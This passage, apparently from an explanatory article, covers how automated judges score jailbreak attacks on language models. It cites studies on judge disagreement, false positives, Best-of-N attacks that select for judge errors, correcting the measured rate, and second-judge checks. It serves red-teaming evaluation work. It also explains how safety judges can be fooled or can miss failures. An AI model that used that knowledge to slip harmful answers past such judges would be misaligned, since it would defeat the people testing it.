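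Judges based on language models also disagree about the same answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while human raters found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Phrase matching missed 7 of the 48 real successes and wrongly flagged 27 other responses. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 and wrongly flagged 6. Raising the cutoff on one judge's five-point scale from 3 to 5 lowered the measured success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

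Missed failures weaken a lower bound. A judge that catches only 27 of 48 failures, as the HarmBench classifier did, needs about 530 clean runs instead of 299 to exclude a true rate of 1%. False positives can produce a false minimum. Suppose none of the 821 small inputs ever fails, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of their answers. A single pass through them has a more than 99.9% chance of producing at least one flag, and breadth-first search would report the first flagged input as a minimum.

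A search can also select for the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with 6,642 answers from four models under five kinds of attack. One judge had flagged every answer as harmful, but human raters agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but it also reports that the most harmful ratings were the rarest, which supports the 22% figure.) On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance.

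Those judges would do better on ordinary answers, since the selection had removed most of the obvious refusals. But a search also keeps only the inputs that its judge flags, so judges may be similarly inaccurate on minimal failing inputs. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's false positives and the lowest afterwards.

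### Correcting the rate and adding a second judge

If the tester knows η and φ, the formula can be reversed to estimate the true rate:

p = (q − φ) ÷ (η − φ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's accuracy from answers with known labels and including the uncertainty of that estimate in the result. The uncertainty can be large. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) measured how often one chatbot's answers beat another's. The simple correction from the 2025 paper gave 90% confidence intervals with average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a more efficient method narrowed them to between 0.35 and 0.44.

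The judge's accuracy may also change as a prompt gets shorter. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) suggests that attacks using strings of nonsense characters produce confused answers more often, and that judges are more likely to mistake those answers for successes. Shortened prompts are often sentence fragments, so error rates measured on the full prompt may not apply to them.

A useful check is to run the final input again and have a second judge label the new answers. New answers can show whether the input failed only by chance during the search, and a second judge can catch mistakes that the first one makes every time. If two judges each wrongly flag 10% of harmless answers and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag only 1% of them.

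In practice, judges make many of the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still often wrong. On answers that all the other judges had mislabelled, three judges' accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. Disagreement from a second judge is therefore a good reason to doubt a result, but agreement is only weak support for it.

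A person can read twenty fresh answers to the shortened prompt to see whether the failure is real and whether it is the one the tester started with. Checking a 12-fragment result for 1-minimality in the same way would also require reading the answers to each of the 12 prompts made by removing one fragment, or 180 answers at 15 runs each.
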